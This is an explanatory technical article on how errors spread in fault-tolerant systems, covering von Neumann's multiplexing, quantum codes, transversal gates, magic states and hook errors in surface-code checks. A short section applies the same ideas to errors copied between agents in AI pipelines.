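# Containing error propagation in fault-tolerant computers and AI agent pipelines

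## Why an error-correcting code is not enough

A fault-tolerant system keeps producing correct results while some of its parts fail. Engineers achieve this through redundancy, giving the system more components, or more copies of its data, than the task would need if everything worked. Redundancy helps only when the spare parts and copies can make up for the damage from a failure. A failure that reaches every copy cannot be corrected this way, however many copies there are. Much of the design of fault-tolerant systems therefore concerns how errors spread from one value to others. Designers of vacuum-tube computers faced this problem in the 1950s. It is now central to quantum computing, and it has returned in a new form in systems where several AI agents pass text to one another.

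### The three-bit repetition code

A fault is an event in which one component behaves incorrectly, and an error is a wrong value or state that the fault leaves behind. Suppose a gate, the elementary component that computes one output bit from a few input bits, misfires once. The fault ends immediately, but the wrong bit remains, and later gates may copy it to many other places even if they work perfectly.

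The simplest way to protect a bit is to store it three times. In the three-bit repetition code, 000 stands for 0 and 111 stands for 1. A group of bits that together stores one protected piece of information is called a block, and its valid states, here 000 and 111, are called codewords. The distance of a code is the smallest number of positions that must change to turn one codeword into another. A code of distance 2t + 1 corrects t errors, because a block with t errors is still closer to its original codeword than to any other. The repetition code has distance three, so it corrects one error.

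A code can correct an error without anyone reading the stored value. *Quantum error correction and fault tolerance* (Spencer, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes the code by two checks, which compare the first bit with the second and the first bit with the third. The results of such checks are called the syndrome. If both checks fail, the first bit differs from the other two. If only the comparison with the second bit fails, the second bit is wrong, and likewise for the third. The word 011 fails both checks, so flipping its first bit restores 111. The word 100 also fails both, and the same correction restores 000, so the syndrome locates the error without revealing whether the block holds a 0 or a 1.

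If each bit flips independently with probability p = 0.01, a majority vote gives the wrong answer when at least two of the three bits flip. This has probability 3p²(1 − p) + p³ = 3p² − 2p³, or about 0.0003. The code therefore reduces the error rate from one in 100 for an unprotected bit to about one in 3,400.

That figure holds only if the decoder never fails. Suppose instead that the decoder's output gate, which emits the majority value, also fails with probability 0.01. The answer is then wrong if the vote is right and the gate fails, or if the vote is wrong and the gate works. The probability of this is 0.01 × 0.9997 + 0.99 × 0.0003, or about 0.0103, which is slightly worse than having no code at all. Extra copies do not fix this. With 500 bits the vote is almost certain to be right, but the answer still passes through one gate that fails one time in 100.

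In *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components* (1952), the mathematician John von Neumann stated the general rule that a machine whose output comes from a single final component cannot be more reliable than that component. In *Von Neumann's Contributions to Automata Theory* (1958), Claude Shannon observed that unreliable parts would have to take the majority vote too, so one would need votes on the votes, and so on. He called it a "Who will watch the watchman" situation.

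### Two gaps

Error-correcting codes come from communication, where Richard Hamming and Claude Shannon developed them in the late 1940s. In the standard model, all the noise is in the channel, and the encoder and decoder work perfectly. In a computer, encoding and decoding are also subject to noise. Gottesman (2009), in *An Introduction to Quantum Error Correction and Fault-Tolerant Quantum Computation*, names two problems that remain even with a good code: how to operate on encoded data without losing the protection, and how to correct errors safely with gates that are themselves noisy.

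The obvious way to operate on encoded data is to decode the block, apply the operation to the bare bit and encode the result again, but this leaves the bit unprotected during the operation. If the gate misfires, the encoder copies the wrong value three times. The result is a valid codeword for the wrong answer, so every later check passes.

Such faults accumulate over the course of a computation. Von Neumann analyzed one bit that circulates through an unreliable component, with probability ε of a fault on each pass. The probability that the bit is correct starts at 1 and approaches one half, with the difference multiplied by 1 − 2ε on each pass. With ε = 0.01, the bit is correct with probability 0.57 after 100 passes, only slightly better than chance.

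The correction circuit can itself introduce errors, since it consists of the same gates as the rest of the machine and acts on every block repeatedly. A faulty comparison produces a wrong syndrome, which makes the circuit flip a correct bit. If the block already had one error, it now has two, and the next round of correction turns it into the wrong codeword. Whether frequent correction removes more errors than it adds depends on both the circuit's layout and the quality of its gates.

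### Elias and the cost of computing on codewords

Computing directly on codewords would avoid decoding, and the codes used in communication are appealing for this because they are efficient. A code's rate is the number of message bits divided by the number of transmitted bits. At any rate below a noisy channel's capacity, there are codes that make the probability of failure as small as one likes. Greater reliability takes longer blocks, but the share of each block that carries data need not fall.

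In 1958 the information theorist Peter Elias asked whether noisy computation has a capacity too. *On the Capacity of Noisy Computations* (Simon, 2011) reviews the work that followed. In Elias's setting, an encoder turns each of the two inputs into a block separately, a noisy circuit combines the blocks position by position, and a decoder reads the result. The encoder and decoder are assumed to be error-free, and these restrictions keep them from doing the computation themselves. Elias's first results were negative. Peterson and Rabin extended them, as did Winograd. Under these assumptions, some operations, including AND, cannot be computed reliably at any positive rate. The share of each block that carries data must shrink toward zero as the required reliability rises.

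A small example illustrates why AND is awkward. Suppose the codewords are the three-bit words with an even number of 1s: 000, 011, 101 and 110. They store two bits of data in three. The bitwise exclusive-or of 011 and 101 is 110, which is also a codeword. Their bitwise AND is 001, which is not a codeword, so a check after the operation would report an error even though every gate had worked. The repetition code, with codewords 000 and 111, avoids this problem because the AND of any two codewords is a codeword. But it stores only one bit per block, so its rate falls toward zero as the block grows.

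The result applies only to particular ways of encoding and decoding. With those schemes, codes for transmission can't be carried over to computation, operation by operation, with only the redundancy they need in communication. Simon points out that this does not exclude a capacity for noisy computation in general, and he obtains a positive one himself by letting the encoder treat the inputs jointly. The result also doesn't rule out reliable computation, for which von Neumann had by then found a method that uses more redundancy, duplicating gates as well as data.

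### Von Neumann's bundles

Von Neumann's 1952 lectures, published in 1956, contain two constructions. The first triples each part of the circuit and passes the copies' outputs through majority gates, layer upon layer. If each gate fails with probability 0.0041, this holds the error probability of every output to 2 percent, however long the computation. But the number of gates roughly triples with each further layer, so a computation 160 steps deep would need about 2 × 10⁷⁶ times as many gates as the original circuit. Each output also still comes from a single final gate, so it can't be more reliable than that gate.

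In the other construction, which von Neumann called multiplexing, a bundle of N wires carries each bit. The bundle represents 1 if at least 93 percent of its wires carry a 1, and 0 if at most 7 percent do. Anything in between counts as a malfunction. The machine's answer is also a bundle, so no single last gate produces it. This partly changes what counts as an output, and von Neumann presented it that way.

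To operate on two bundles, the machine uses N separate gates. Gate 1 takes wire 1 of each input bundle and drives wire 1 of the output bundle, gate 2 does the same for the wires numbered 2, and so on. Transversal operations in quantum computing follow the same pattern. A faulty gate spoils only one of the N output wires, but errors already on the input wires still accumulate. Suppose each gate fails with probability 0.005, the value von Neumann used in his estimates, and two bundles both represent 1, with 2 percent of the wires in each wrong. An AND gate gives the right output only if both of its input wires are right, which happens for 0.98 × 0.98, or 96 percent, of the gates. With the gates' own faults included, about 4.4 percent of the output wires are wrong. Combining two such output bundles in the same way would raise this to about 9 percent, which is already a malfunction.

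So a restoring stage has to follow each operation. It splits every wire into three, shuffles the resulting 3N wires, and feeds them in threes to N majority gates, whose outputs form the new bundle. If a share α of the wires is wrong, a majority gate receives at least two wrong inputs with probability 3α² − 2α³, the same formula as for the three-bit code. For α = 0.044 this is just under 0.6 percent. The majority gates are as unreliable as the other gates and add about 0.5 percent, which leaves about 1.1 percent of the wires wrong. The input bundles had 2 percent of their wires wrong, so the restoring stage has removed more errors than the operation added. If the machine keeps alternating operations and restoring stages, the share of wrong wires after each restoring stage settles near 0.6 percent.

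The share never reaches zero, since the last layer of gates always adds new errors. This does no harm as long as the share stays well below 7 percent, and in a large bundle it would take hundreds of separate faults at about the same time to push it past that limit. Von Neumann estimated the probability of a malfunction per operation for a version of the scheme with a single type of two-input gate. His estimate was about 3 in 100 with 1,000 wires per bundle, and two or three in ten billion with 10,000 wires.

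The scheme depends on the shuffling, which sends the three branches of each wire to different majority gates. If one wire is wrong, two healthy wires normally outvote it at each of those gates. Without the shuffling, each gate would receive three branches of the same wire, so the vote would always be unanimous and the gate would correct no errors.

If a single gate replaces the N gates of an operation and its output fans out to all N wires, then every wire in the bundle is wrong when that gate fails. The restoring stage cannot correct the error, because the wires all agree on the wrong value. The probability of failure is again about 0.005, whether the bundle has 100 wires or a million. For a bundle of 10,000 wires, that is more than ten million times higher than with N separate gates. A single majority gate that read the bundle and set all the wires anew would do the same harm, even though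 its purpose is correction. The redundancy helps only if no single component can affect more than a small part of the bundle.

Failures must also be independent. Von Neumann assumed this for simplicity, but remarked that dependent failures would be much more realistic. His calculation also requires the gates' failure probability, ε, to be below 0.0107, a first instance of what later authors call a threshold.

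Von Neumann calculated that a machine with 2,500 vacuum tubes would need bundles of about 14,000 wires to run for eight hours between errors, and he called the technique impractical for the components of his day. The redundancy needed does grow slowly with the size of the task, though. *Reliable Computation in the Presence of Noise* (Pippenger, 1986) recounts that von Neumann argued informally that a reliable version of a circuit with L gates needs on the order of L log L gates, and that Dobrushin and Ortyukov later proved it.

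### What changes with qubits

Ordinary computers now have much of this protection built in. As Gottesman notes, a digital computer holds each bit in a large number of electrons and, after every step, returns it to the value that most of them represent. Each wire is in effect a bundle with its own restoring stage. A quantum computer lacks this redundancy because its unit of data, the qubit, is typically one particle or a few. Spencer and colleagues put the error rates of today's physical qubits at 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³, while large computations may need rates of 10⁻⁹ or less.

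The state of a qubit is a superposition α|0⟩ + β|1⟩, where α and β are complex numbers and the brackets mark 0 and 1 as quantum states. Measurement gives 0 with probability |α|² and 1 with probability |β|², and leaves the qubit in the state that matches the outcome, so α and β are lost. A bit-flip error exchanges |0⟩ and |1⟩, much like a bit flip in an ordinary computer. A phase-flip error, which has no counterpart in an ordinary computer, changes the sign of β and turns the state into α|0⟩ − β|1⟩. A code that can correct a bit flip, a phase flip or both together on any one qubit can also correct any other single-qubit error, because every such error is a mathematical combination of these.

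Keeping a backup is also impossible, because no operation copies every possible quantum state. Physicists call this the no-cloning theorem. Suppose a device turns |0⟩ into |00⟩ and |1⟩ into |11⟩. Because quantum operations are linear, it would turn α|0⟩ + β|1⟩ into α|00⟩ + β|11⟩. Two independent copies would be (α|0⟩ + β|1⟩)(α|0⟩ + β|1⟩), which also contains |01⟩ and |10⟩.

Quantum codes therefore spread one qubit's state over several qubits without duplicating it. The quantum repetition code stores it as α|000⟩ + β|111⟩. Reading all three qubits and taking a majority would destroy the superposition, so the machine measures only whether pairs of qubits agree. To compare the first two, it uses an ancilla, a helper qubit that starts as |0⟩. Two gates flip the ancilla once if the first qubit is 1 and once if the second is, and then the machine measures only the ancilla. If a bit flip hits the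 second qubit, the state becomes α|010⟩ + β|101⟩. The first two qubits disagree in both terms, so the measurement gives 1 with certainty and leaves α and β unchanged. This code cannot detect phase flips, because α|000⟩ − β|111⟩ is also a valid encoded state. The first code to correct both kinds of error used nine qubits.

Both of the earlier problems are worse in a quantum computer. Decoding the data before an operation would expose a quantum state that cannot be copied, and every check makes the data interact with another qubit that may be faulty.

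### Agent pipelines

AI agent pipelines are a newer kind of system made of unreliable components that work on one another's output. An AI agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop, so that the model can take actions and read their results. In a pipeline, an agent called the orchestrator divides a task among other agents, called subagents, and combines their results. An agent's context is all the text that the model receives before it produces its next output, including instructions, documents, messages from other agents, and the output of tools, which are programs the agent can call, such as a search engine or a calculator. An agent may also write records to a memory store, from which the system later retrieves them into the context of the same agent or of others. If a subagent misreads a figure in a document, the misreading is a fault and the wrong figure in its report is an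 error. The orchestrator may then copy that figure into its instructions to five other subagents, which use the wrong number even though they make no mistakes of their own. A block that reads 010 is visibly damaged, but a wrong figure in a fluent report looks just like a right one, and a pipeline has no syndrome to measure unless its designers build in a check.

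## How transversal operations limit the spread of errors

### How a perfect gate spreads an error

The controlled-NOT gate, or CNOT, flips a target qubit if a control qubit is 1. It therefore exchanges |10⟩ and |11⟩ and leaves |00⟩ and |01⟩ unchanged. Quantum codes use it to compare data qubits, with each data qubit as a control and an ancilla as the target. A quantum computer needs some two-qubit gate of this kind because single-qubit gates can't make qubits interact.

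Suppose the control should be 0, but a bit flip has turned it into 1. The CNOT then flips the target, which should have stayed the same. Both qubits are now wrong, even though the gate worked correctly.

Phase flips travel the other way, from target to control. A phase flip on the target changes the sign of every term in which the target is 1. If a is the control's value and b the target's, this multiplies the term by (−1)^b. The gate replaces b with c = a ⊕ b, where ⊕ is exclusive-or. Since b = a ⊕ c, the factor equals (−1)^a(−1)^c, which is the effect of a phase flip on both qubits. Bit flips on the target and phase flips on the control do not spread.

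A CNOT between two qubits of the same block can turn one error into two, and a distance-three code is only guaranteed to correct one. Eastin and Knill (2008) point out in *Restrictions on Transversal Encoded Quantum Gate Sets* that an operation that couples all the qubits of a block might turn an error on one qubit into an error on every qubit.

### The condition for a fault-tolerant gate

Gottesman uses the word gadget for a small circuit that performs one operation, or one round of correction, on encoded data. Suppose the blocks entering a gate gadget have r₁, r₂, … errors, and s components of the gadget fail. A waiting qubit counts as a component, and a faulty two-qubit gate may leave any error on both of its qubits. The gadget is fault-tolerant if it meets two requirements whenever the total r₁ + r₂ + … + s is at most t, the number of errors the code corrects. Each outgoing block must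 contain no more errors than this total, and perfectly decoding the outgoing blocks must give the same result as applying the intended gate to the perfectly decoded inputs. The perfect decoder is hypothetical and is used only to define the correct result.

The limit on the number of errors would not be enough alone, because the errors in a block are counted by its distance from the nearest codeword, even if that codeword is wrong. For instance, a gate that misfires during decoding produces a wrong codeword that has no errors by this count.

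The limit adds up the errors from all the incoming blocks, so it allows errors to spread from one block to another. A gate that makes two blocks interact can hardly prevent this spread, but one error must not become several in the same block.

### Transversal operations

In a transversal operation, position i of a block interacts only with position i of other blocks, as in von Neumann's bundles.

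A transversal operation is fault-tolerant because each incoming error or gate fault can cause at most one error in each outgoing block. An outgoing block can have an error at a given position only if an incoming block already had an error there or the gate at that position failed. If the incoming blocks have r₁, r₂, … errors and s gates fail, each outgoing block therefore has at most r₁ + r₂ + … + s errors. If this total is at most t, the result also decodes correctly, because all the errors can be treated as if they had occurred after a perfect gate, and a perfect decoder removes up to t errors from each block.

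The standard example is the seven-qubit Steane code, which stores one logical (protected) qubit in seven physical ones and has distance three. To perform a CNOT between two logical qubits, the machine applies seven physical CNOTs in parallel, each from one qubit in the control block to the qubit in the same position in the target block. The code represents logical 0 as a superposition of eight seven-bit words and logical 1 as a superposition of their complements. The exclusive-or of two words from the same set is always in the 0 set, and the exclusive-or of words from different sets is always in the 1 set. The seven CNOTs write the bitwise exclusive-or of the two blocks into the target block, so they also perform a CNOT on the logical qubits. The same construction works for every CSS code, a large family in which each check tests either bit values or phases, but not both.

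Suppose both blocks arrive without errors and the third of the seven CNOTs fails. At worst, it damages qubit 3 of the control block and qubit 3 of the target block. Each block then has one error, which the code corrects. Or suppose all seven gates work, but the control block arrives with a bit flip on qubit 5. Both blocks then leave with a bit flip on qubit 5, and the code can again correct each one.

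But if the control block has a bit flip on qubit 5 and the target block has one on qubit 2, the target block has both after the gate. Error correction then turns it into the wrong codeword, even though each block was repairable before the gate. Gottesman's condition doesn't cover this case, because the total of two errors exceeds t = 1. Blocks therefore need correction often enough that a gate rarely acts on two damaged ones.

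Experimenters have built this gate. *Characterizing physical and logical errors in a transversal CNOT* (2025) reports measurements of seven CNOTs in a register of 16 ions. The gates had similar errors, except that one differed noticeably from the others in two types of error.

### Why the pairing has to stay fixed

A single gate meets the condition if each qubit interacts with only one qubit of the other block, whichever one that is, but Gottesman shows that two such gates in a row may not meet it.

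Suppose the first gate applies CNOTs from block A to block B but pairs different positions, so that qubit 1 of A controls qubit 2 of B. A bit flip on qubit 1 of A spreads to qubit 2 of B, leaving one error in each block. An ordinary transversal CNOT with B as the control then copies the error from qubit 2 of B to qubit 2 of A. One bit flip has now caused errors on two qubits of block A, which a distance-three code cannot reliably correct. If both gates had been transversal, the error would have spread to qubit 1 of B and back to qubit 1 of A, where the second flip would have cancelled the first.

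This happens in the Bacon–Shor codes, where the logical Hadamard gate, which exchanges bit flips and phase flips, rearranges the positions in the block. Eastin and Knill note that a single faulty gate can therefore cause two errors in one block in some sequences of Hadamards and CNOTs. The remedy is to check for errors before blocks interact under a new pairing.

### Decoders that follow errors between blocks

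Transversal gates keep errors from spreading within a block, but they still copy errors between blocks. This copying is predictable, so a decoder, the program that infers errors from the syndrome, can make use of it. If a bit flip spreads from the control block to the target block, it triggers the same check in both. A decoder that processes the two blocks together can infer that one error spread, instead of treating it as two separate errors.

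Cain, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Correlated decoding of logical algorithms with transversal gates*, simulated a transversal CNOT between two surface codes, in which qubits sit in a square grid and each check covers a small group of neighbors. In their simplest noise model, bit and phase flips occurred on individual qubits just before the gate, and the checks were perfect. The threshold, the physical error rate below which larger codes have fewer logical errors, was 4.9 percent when each block was decoded alone and 10.1 percent when the two were decoded jointly. Joint decoding therefore about doubled the threshold when every error could spread through the gate, but it gave no advantage when all the errors came after the gate and none spread.

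The larger practical benefit is speed. Check measurements are noisy too, so conventional designs repeat them about d times per logical gate, where d is the code's distance, to distinguish false readings from real errors. A joint decoder can instead compare readings from both blocks before and after a gate. In a simulation of four surface codes with a 0.1 percent chance of failure per physical operation, Cain's team found that they could run one round of checks for every two layers of CNOTs without raising the logical error rate. But they used an exact decoder whose running time can grow exponentially.

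Cain, Bluvstein and colleagues (2025), in *Fast correlated decoding of transversal logical algorithms*, found a faster way to decode these circuits. Near a transversal CNOT, one false reading can affect three comparisons between successive readings, but matching, the standard fast decoder, can only handle errors that affect two. Their method traces each logical measurement, or product of measurements, backward through the circuit and uses only the checks along its path, where a false reading affects just two comparisons. They tested it on ten surface codes and 14 layers of random gates, with one round of checks after each layer and noise on individual operations, including the checks. The threshold was 0.718 percent, comparable to that for storing one logical qubit.

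The 2025 paper also warned against decoding one block at a time and copying the inferred corrections to the next, which can cause logical errors when there are so few rounds of checks. Webber, Sadana and colleagues (2026) showed in *High-Accuracy Propagation-Assisted Local Decoding for Fast Transversal Clifford Circuits* that this approach can be made to work. Their decoder first decodes each block separately to estimate which errors were present just before each CNOT. It then works out where those errors would have spread, removes their effects from the other block's record and decodes again, repeating this until the estimates stop changing.

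The new decoder's logical error rate kept falling as the code distance grew on a circuit that entangles three logical qubits, where the older block-by-block method had failed. Gates, preparation, waiting and measurement all had error rates of 0.3 percent in this test. At distance 19, the new decoder made about half as many logical errors as the 2025 method. With ten full rounds of checks before the first gate, it made one twenty-fifth as many, so much of the larger gain comes from the extra rounds.

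Webber and colleagues also ran a circuit of 32 random layers, with error rates of 0.1 percent for two-qubit gates and measurements and 0.01 percent for preparation, waiting and single-qubit gates. At distance 11, their decoder's logical error rate was about a quarter that of a rival message-passing decoder and a fifteenth that of a decoder that traces measurements backward. All three account for errors spreading between blocks, so these figures are little help in estimating how much worse a decoder would perform if it ignored that spread.

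The hardest circuits had CNOTs that alternated in direction between the same two blocks. An error can pass from one block to the other and back, so the estimate for each block depends on the estimate for the other. For these circuits, the decoder needed about d/4 rounds of checks between gates, still fewer than the conventional d.

Even with good decoding, the spread of errors raises the logical error rate. In *Transversal architecture for megaquop-scale quantum simulation with neutral atoms*, Ismail, Chen and colleagues (2026) simulated four logical operations using a noise model based on current neutral-atom machines. The model included frequent phase flips, errors from moving the atoms, stray effects of the laser pulses, and lost atoms. The CNOT had the highest error rate of the four operations, partly because it involves two blocks and partly because its errors are harder to decode.

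### Why no code has every gate

The seven-qubit code has three useful transversal gates: the CNOT, the Hadamard, and the S gate, which multiplies the |1⟩ part of a state by i. The machine performs a logical Hadamard by applying a Hadamard to each of the seven qubits, and a logical S by applying the inverse of S to each. Together the three gates generate the Clifford gates, which always turn combinations of bit and phase flips into other such combinations. An ordinary computer can efficiently simulate a circuit made only of Clifford gates, so a useful quantum computer needs at least one other gate. Adding the T gate, which multiplies the |1⟩ part by e^{iπ/4}, makes the set universal, meaning that its gates can approximate any quantum operation as closely as one likes.

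The seven-qubit code has no transversal T gate. Some other codes have one but lack a transversal version of another gate. Eastin and Knill proved that no code can detect every error on a single position and also have a universal set of transversal gates.

Their proof relies on gates that do almost nothing. Suppose a code had a continuous range of transversal gates, from the identity through very small rotations to large ones. A very small rotation equals the identity plus a small sum of terms that each act on just one position. The code detects any change at a single position as an error, so neither such a change nor a sum of them can alter the encoded data without showing up in the checks. If the small rotation keeps the block within the code, as a logical gate must, it therefore leaves the encoded data unchanged. The large rotations also leave it unchanged, because they are built up from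 small ones.

The transversal gates that do have an effect must therefore be separated by gaps. The set of all transversal operations is bounded, so it can contain only finitely many such gates. Combining them only produces gates in the same finite set, so they can't produce every operation on even one qubit, because those operations form a continuum. The argument also covers gates between blocks if one treats the i-th qubits of all the blocks as a single unit.

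The theorem assumes that the code detects errors with certainty. Alexander (2025), in *A new approximate Eastin-Knill theorem*, works out what becomes possible if recovery may sometimes fail. One example stores a qubit in 100 three-level particles and has universal transversal gates, but when one particle is lost, recovery fails with probability 0.005, which is far too often for a large computation. The theorem also assumes that the code protects against all local errors, and *Universal transversal gates* (2024) shows that it need not hold otherwise. In practice, designers have mostly avoided this limit by using measurements, since the theorem covers only gates without them.

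### Supplying the missing gate

A machine can perform a T gate on encoded data without applying one to the data directly. It prepares a second block in the state |0⟩ + e^{iπ/4}|1⟩ (leaving out a constant factor), which physicists call a magic state. If the data block is in the state α|0⟩ + β|1⟩, a transversal CNOT from the data block to the magic block gives

α|0⟩(|0⟩ + e^{iπ/4}|1⟩) + β|1⟩(|1⟩ + e^{iπ/4}|0⟩).

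The machine then measures the magic block. If the result is 0, the data block is in the state α|0⟩ + e^{iπ/4}β|1⟩, which is what a T gate would have produced. If the result is 1, the state is e^{iπ/4}α|0⟩ + β|1⟩. An S gate turns this into e^{iπ/4}α|0⟩ + iβ|1⟩, which is the first state multiplied by an overall factor of e^{iπ/4} that has no physical effect. With the seven-qubit code, the CNOT, the measurement and the S gate are all transversal, so none of them spreads an error within the data block.

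The only difficult step left is preparing the magic state. This is an improvement because, as Gottesman points out, the state is known in advance. The machine can test it thoroughly before using it on any data and discard it if a test fails. It can't do this with a data block, whose state is unknown and can't be copied. The tests are important because a block that holds the wrong magic state may still be a valid codeword. The block would then pass all the code's own checks, and the wrong gate would be applied to the data undetected.

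The two main ways to obtain clean magic states are distillation, which consumes many noisy states to produce fewer, better ones, and cultivation, which relies heavily on discarding states that fail a check. *Composable Quantum Fault-Tolerance* (He, Nguyen and Pattison, 2025) proved that surface codes with transversal gates and distilled magic states have a constant noise threshold. Researchers had long relied on this result with only a proof sketch. But Ismail and colleagues estimate that even cultivation uses at least ten times as much qubit-time (qubits multiplied by time) as a transversal Clifford gate.

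Their own design reduces this by giving up some protection. Many simulations of physical systems need only rotations by small angles, and the design prepares a state for each rotation directly, without full fault tolerance. The error rate of such a state is roughly proportional to the angle times the physical error rate. Larger codes do not remove this error, so it limits the total angle a computation can use.

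Magic states also help with decoding. A decoder that traces measurements backward could face an ever larger problem as the computation gets longer. But each magic state brings a measurement, and once the decoder has dealt with it, that part of the record need not be processed again. In *Bounded decoding complexity in transversal circuits with magic state injection*, Sieberer and Giudice (2026) simulated random circuits and found that the average size of each new decoding problem levels off at a value that depends on how often magic states appear, not on the circuit's length or number of qubits.

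### Gates within a block

The surface code has no transversal S gate, so designers use fold-transversal gates, which allow some interactions within a block. If the square grid were folded along a diagonal, each qubit off the diagonal would land on a partner. A fold-transversal gate applies two-qubit gates to these pairs and single-qubit gates along the diagonal, so one error can become two, but in a predictable pattern. The gate between partners is often a controlled-Z, which changes the sign of |11⟩ and turns a bit flip on one qubit into a bit flip there plus a phase flip on its partner. Separate checks detect bit flips and phase flips, so a decoder can identify the pair even in a code that cannot correct every combination of two errors.

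This protection is weaker than that of a transversal gate. Webber and colleagues tested a related S gate for a compact version of the surface code, which tolerates any single fault only at distance five or more. They also compared plain matching, which ignores the spread of errors, with two decoders that account for it, their own and one that traces measurements backward. In a circuit of repeated S gates, with the 0.1 percent noise model described above, plain matching did worst. At distance nine, their own decoder had a logical error rate of about 2.5 × 10⁻⁵, against 10⁻⁴ for the one that traces measurements backward.

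The blocks discussed so far each hold one logical qubit. Blocks that hold several need fewer physical qubits per logical qubit, but Chakraborty and Gottesman (2026), in *No-Go Theorem on Fault Tolerant Gadgets for Multiple Logical Qubits*, proved that this makes it harder to keep gates from spreading errors. The proof covers stabilizer codes, which include all CSS codes, and logical gates built from physical Clifford gates. Transversal gates cannot provide all the logical Clifford gates when a block holds more than one logical qubit, and neither can fold-transversal gates with a fixed pairing when it holds more than two.

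The proof starts with the number of repetitions needed to return a gate to the identity, ignoring bit and phase flips. Every single-qubit Clifford gate needs one, two or three, so six repetitions of any transversal gate built from such gates restore every physical qubit, and therefore the logical qubits. But some Clifford gates on two logical qubits need five repetitions. Six is not a multiple of five, so no transversal gate of this kind can perform them.

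In general, a block with k logical qubits needs gates that act on groups of at least k physical qubits, and such gates can spread one error to k qubits. For example, k blocks of the seven-qubit code reach this minimum when treated as one large block. The transversal CNOTs between the original blocks then act within the large block and can spread a single error to k of its qubits. The spread is harmless here because each of those qubits belongs to a different group of seven with its own checks. A code that packs its logical qubits more tightly doesn't necessarily offer this protection.

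Two-qubit gates are enough to implement all the logical Clifford gates of any stabilizer code if the pairing of qubits can change from one gate to the next. But each new pairing can spread errors further, as in Gottesman's counterexample.

Some logical gates can be performed without any physical interaction between qubits. Koh, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Entangling logical qubits without physical operations*, studied codes in which swapping some of the physical qubits performs a CNOT between logical qubits of the same block. The smallest such code stores two logical qubits in four physical ones. The machine's software can relabel the qubits instead of moving them, so there is no physical gate that could fail or spread an error.

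Simulations tested a code with 64 physical and four logical qubits per block by entangling 64 logical qubits, with noise modeled on neutral-atom machines and a physical error rate of 0.1 percent. The error was about 56 times lower than with surface codes using nearly the same number of physical qubits. This required discarding about three quarters of the prepared blocks.

Chakraborty and Gottesman proved that relabeling cannot supply all the Clifford gates for several logical qubits, even when combined with single-qubit gates. The codes that Koh and colleagues found also have checks that each involve many qubits, so correction takes more resources. Relabeling also changes which physical qubits interact in the next transversal gate between blocks, so errors left from an earlier gate could spread back to a different position. In their simulations, Koh and colleagues ran a round of checks for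 every CNOT between blocks.

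## Correcting errors with circuits that can themselves fail

A transversal gate keeps each error at its own position in the block. Error checks are harder to build this way because the result of each check depends on several qubits in the same block. In the simplest circuit for a check, one ancilla interacts with each of those qubits in turn, so a single error on the ancilla can spread to several of them.

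### How one ancilla fault becomes two data errors

X₁ denotes a bit flip on qubit 1. The check X₁X₂X₃X₄ tests whether flipping qubits 1 through 4 leaves the block's state unchanged, as it does for every valid encoded state. If one of the four has had a phase flip, flipping them all reverses the sign of the state.

To measure the check, the machine prepares an ancilla in the state |0⟩ + |1⟩ (omitting constant factors here and below) and uses it as the control of four CNOTs, one onto each data qubit. The |1⟩ part of the ancilla flips all four data qubits, and the |0⟩ part flips none. The ancilla ends in |0⟩ + |1⟩ if the four flips leave the data's state unchanged, and in |0⟩ − |1⟩ if they reverse its sign. The final measurement distinguishes these two states.

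If a bit flip hits the ancilla after the second CNOT, the part of the superposition that has already flipped qubits 1 and 2 flips nothing more, while the part that had flipped nothing now flips qubits 3 and 4. Both amount to the same error, because flipping all four qubits has no effect on a valid state, and X₁X₂ followed by all four flips is X₃X₄. The data block is therefore left with bit flips on qubits 3 and 4. The check's result doesn't reveal this error, because a bit flip on the ancilla only exchanges |0⟩ and |1⟩, and the measurement detects only the sign between them.

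Physicists call errors of this kind hook errors. *Reinforcement Learning for Syndrome Extraction* (Ye, Pabla and Palsberg, 2026) uses the same check to show how much the timing matters. A bit flip before the first CNOT flips all four data qubits, which is harmless. A bit flip after the first CNOT leaves X₂X₃X₄, which is therefore equivalent to the single error X₁. One after the third CNOT leaves only X₄. So in a four-qubit check, only a bit flip between the second and third CNOTs is dangerous. Longer checks have more such places. *Bare-ancilla fault-tolerant syndrome extraction* (Gupta, Bhattacharyya and colleagues, 2026) proves that bit flips on the ancilla of a check on w qubits can leave at most w − 3 different errors that are not equivalent to a single-qubit error.

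### Gate order and the effective distance

The order of a check's CNOTs doesn't change its result when there are no faults, but it determines which two qubits a hook error affects.

The distance-five surface code has 25 data qubits, and most of its checks cover a square of four. The shortest undetectable bit-flip error that changes the encoded data is a chain of five flips between opposite sides of the grid, for example from top to bottom. In *Proxima*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compare two gate orders for the X checks of this code. In the Z-shaped order, the ancilla interacts with the top two qubits of its square and then the bottom two. A hook error therefore flips two qubits that lie perpendicular to the chain, and extends the chain no more than a single flip would. In the N-shaped order, the ancilla interacts with one column and then the other, so a hook error flips two qubits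 that are both in the chain. Two hook errors in consecutive rounds and one ordinary data error then make up all five flips, and no check detects them.

The circuit-level distance is the smallest number of faults, anywhere in the circuit, that can change the encoded data undetected. It is five with the Z-shaped order and three with the N-shaped order, even though the code and the gates are the same. The circuit can therefore survive any two faults with the Z-shaped order, but can only be relied on to survive one with the N-shaped order. At low physical error rates p, the logical error rate is roughly proportional to p³ with the Z-shaped order and p² with the N-shaped order.

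Reversing a bad order in every second round restores most of the lost distance. In *Surface code off-the-hook*, Kishony and Fowler (2026) put the distance at d − 1 with this alternation, compared with about d/2 for a fixed bad order. The improvement comes from timing. When the ancilla spreads its error, some neighboring checks have already read their qubits in that round, so one end of the hook error shows up in the current round and the other in the next. Another hook error can extend the chain undetected only if it starts where and when the previous one ended. With a fixed order, the next round's hooks meet this condition, and a series of them can cross the grid. With alternating orders, the next round's hooks run the opposite way in time, so connecting them takes an extra fault, such as a false check reading, which cancels the fault that the additional hook would have saved. A chain can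 therefore gain from only one hook, which shortens it by one fault.

That leaves a distance-five code with a distance of four, which is better than three but still guarantees the correction of only one fault. Kishony and Fowler consider this loss significant for the small codes of near-term machines, and they propose an order that avoids it. The ancilla interacts first with two diagonally opposite qubits of its square and then with the other two. The resulting hook errors lie on a diagonal, so they don't shorten an error chain in either direction, and the circuit keeps the full distance. One round takes six time steps on hardware that can measure and reset some qubits while it applies gates to others. On hardware that can't, it takes eight or nine, compared with seven for the usual mixture of N-shaped and Z-shaped orders.

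The diagonal order is most useful during computation. For a single stored qubit, designers can point every hook error across the dangerous direction. As *No More Hooks in the Surface Code* (2026) explains, these errors still occur but do not reduce the code's distance. But logical operations often join patches of surface code, and the dangerous direction then varies from place to place, making a short, safe order much harder to find.

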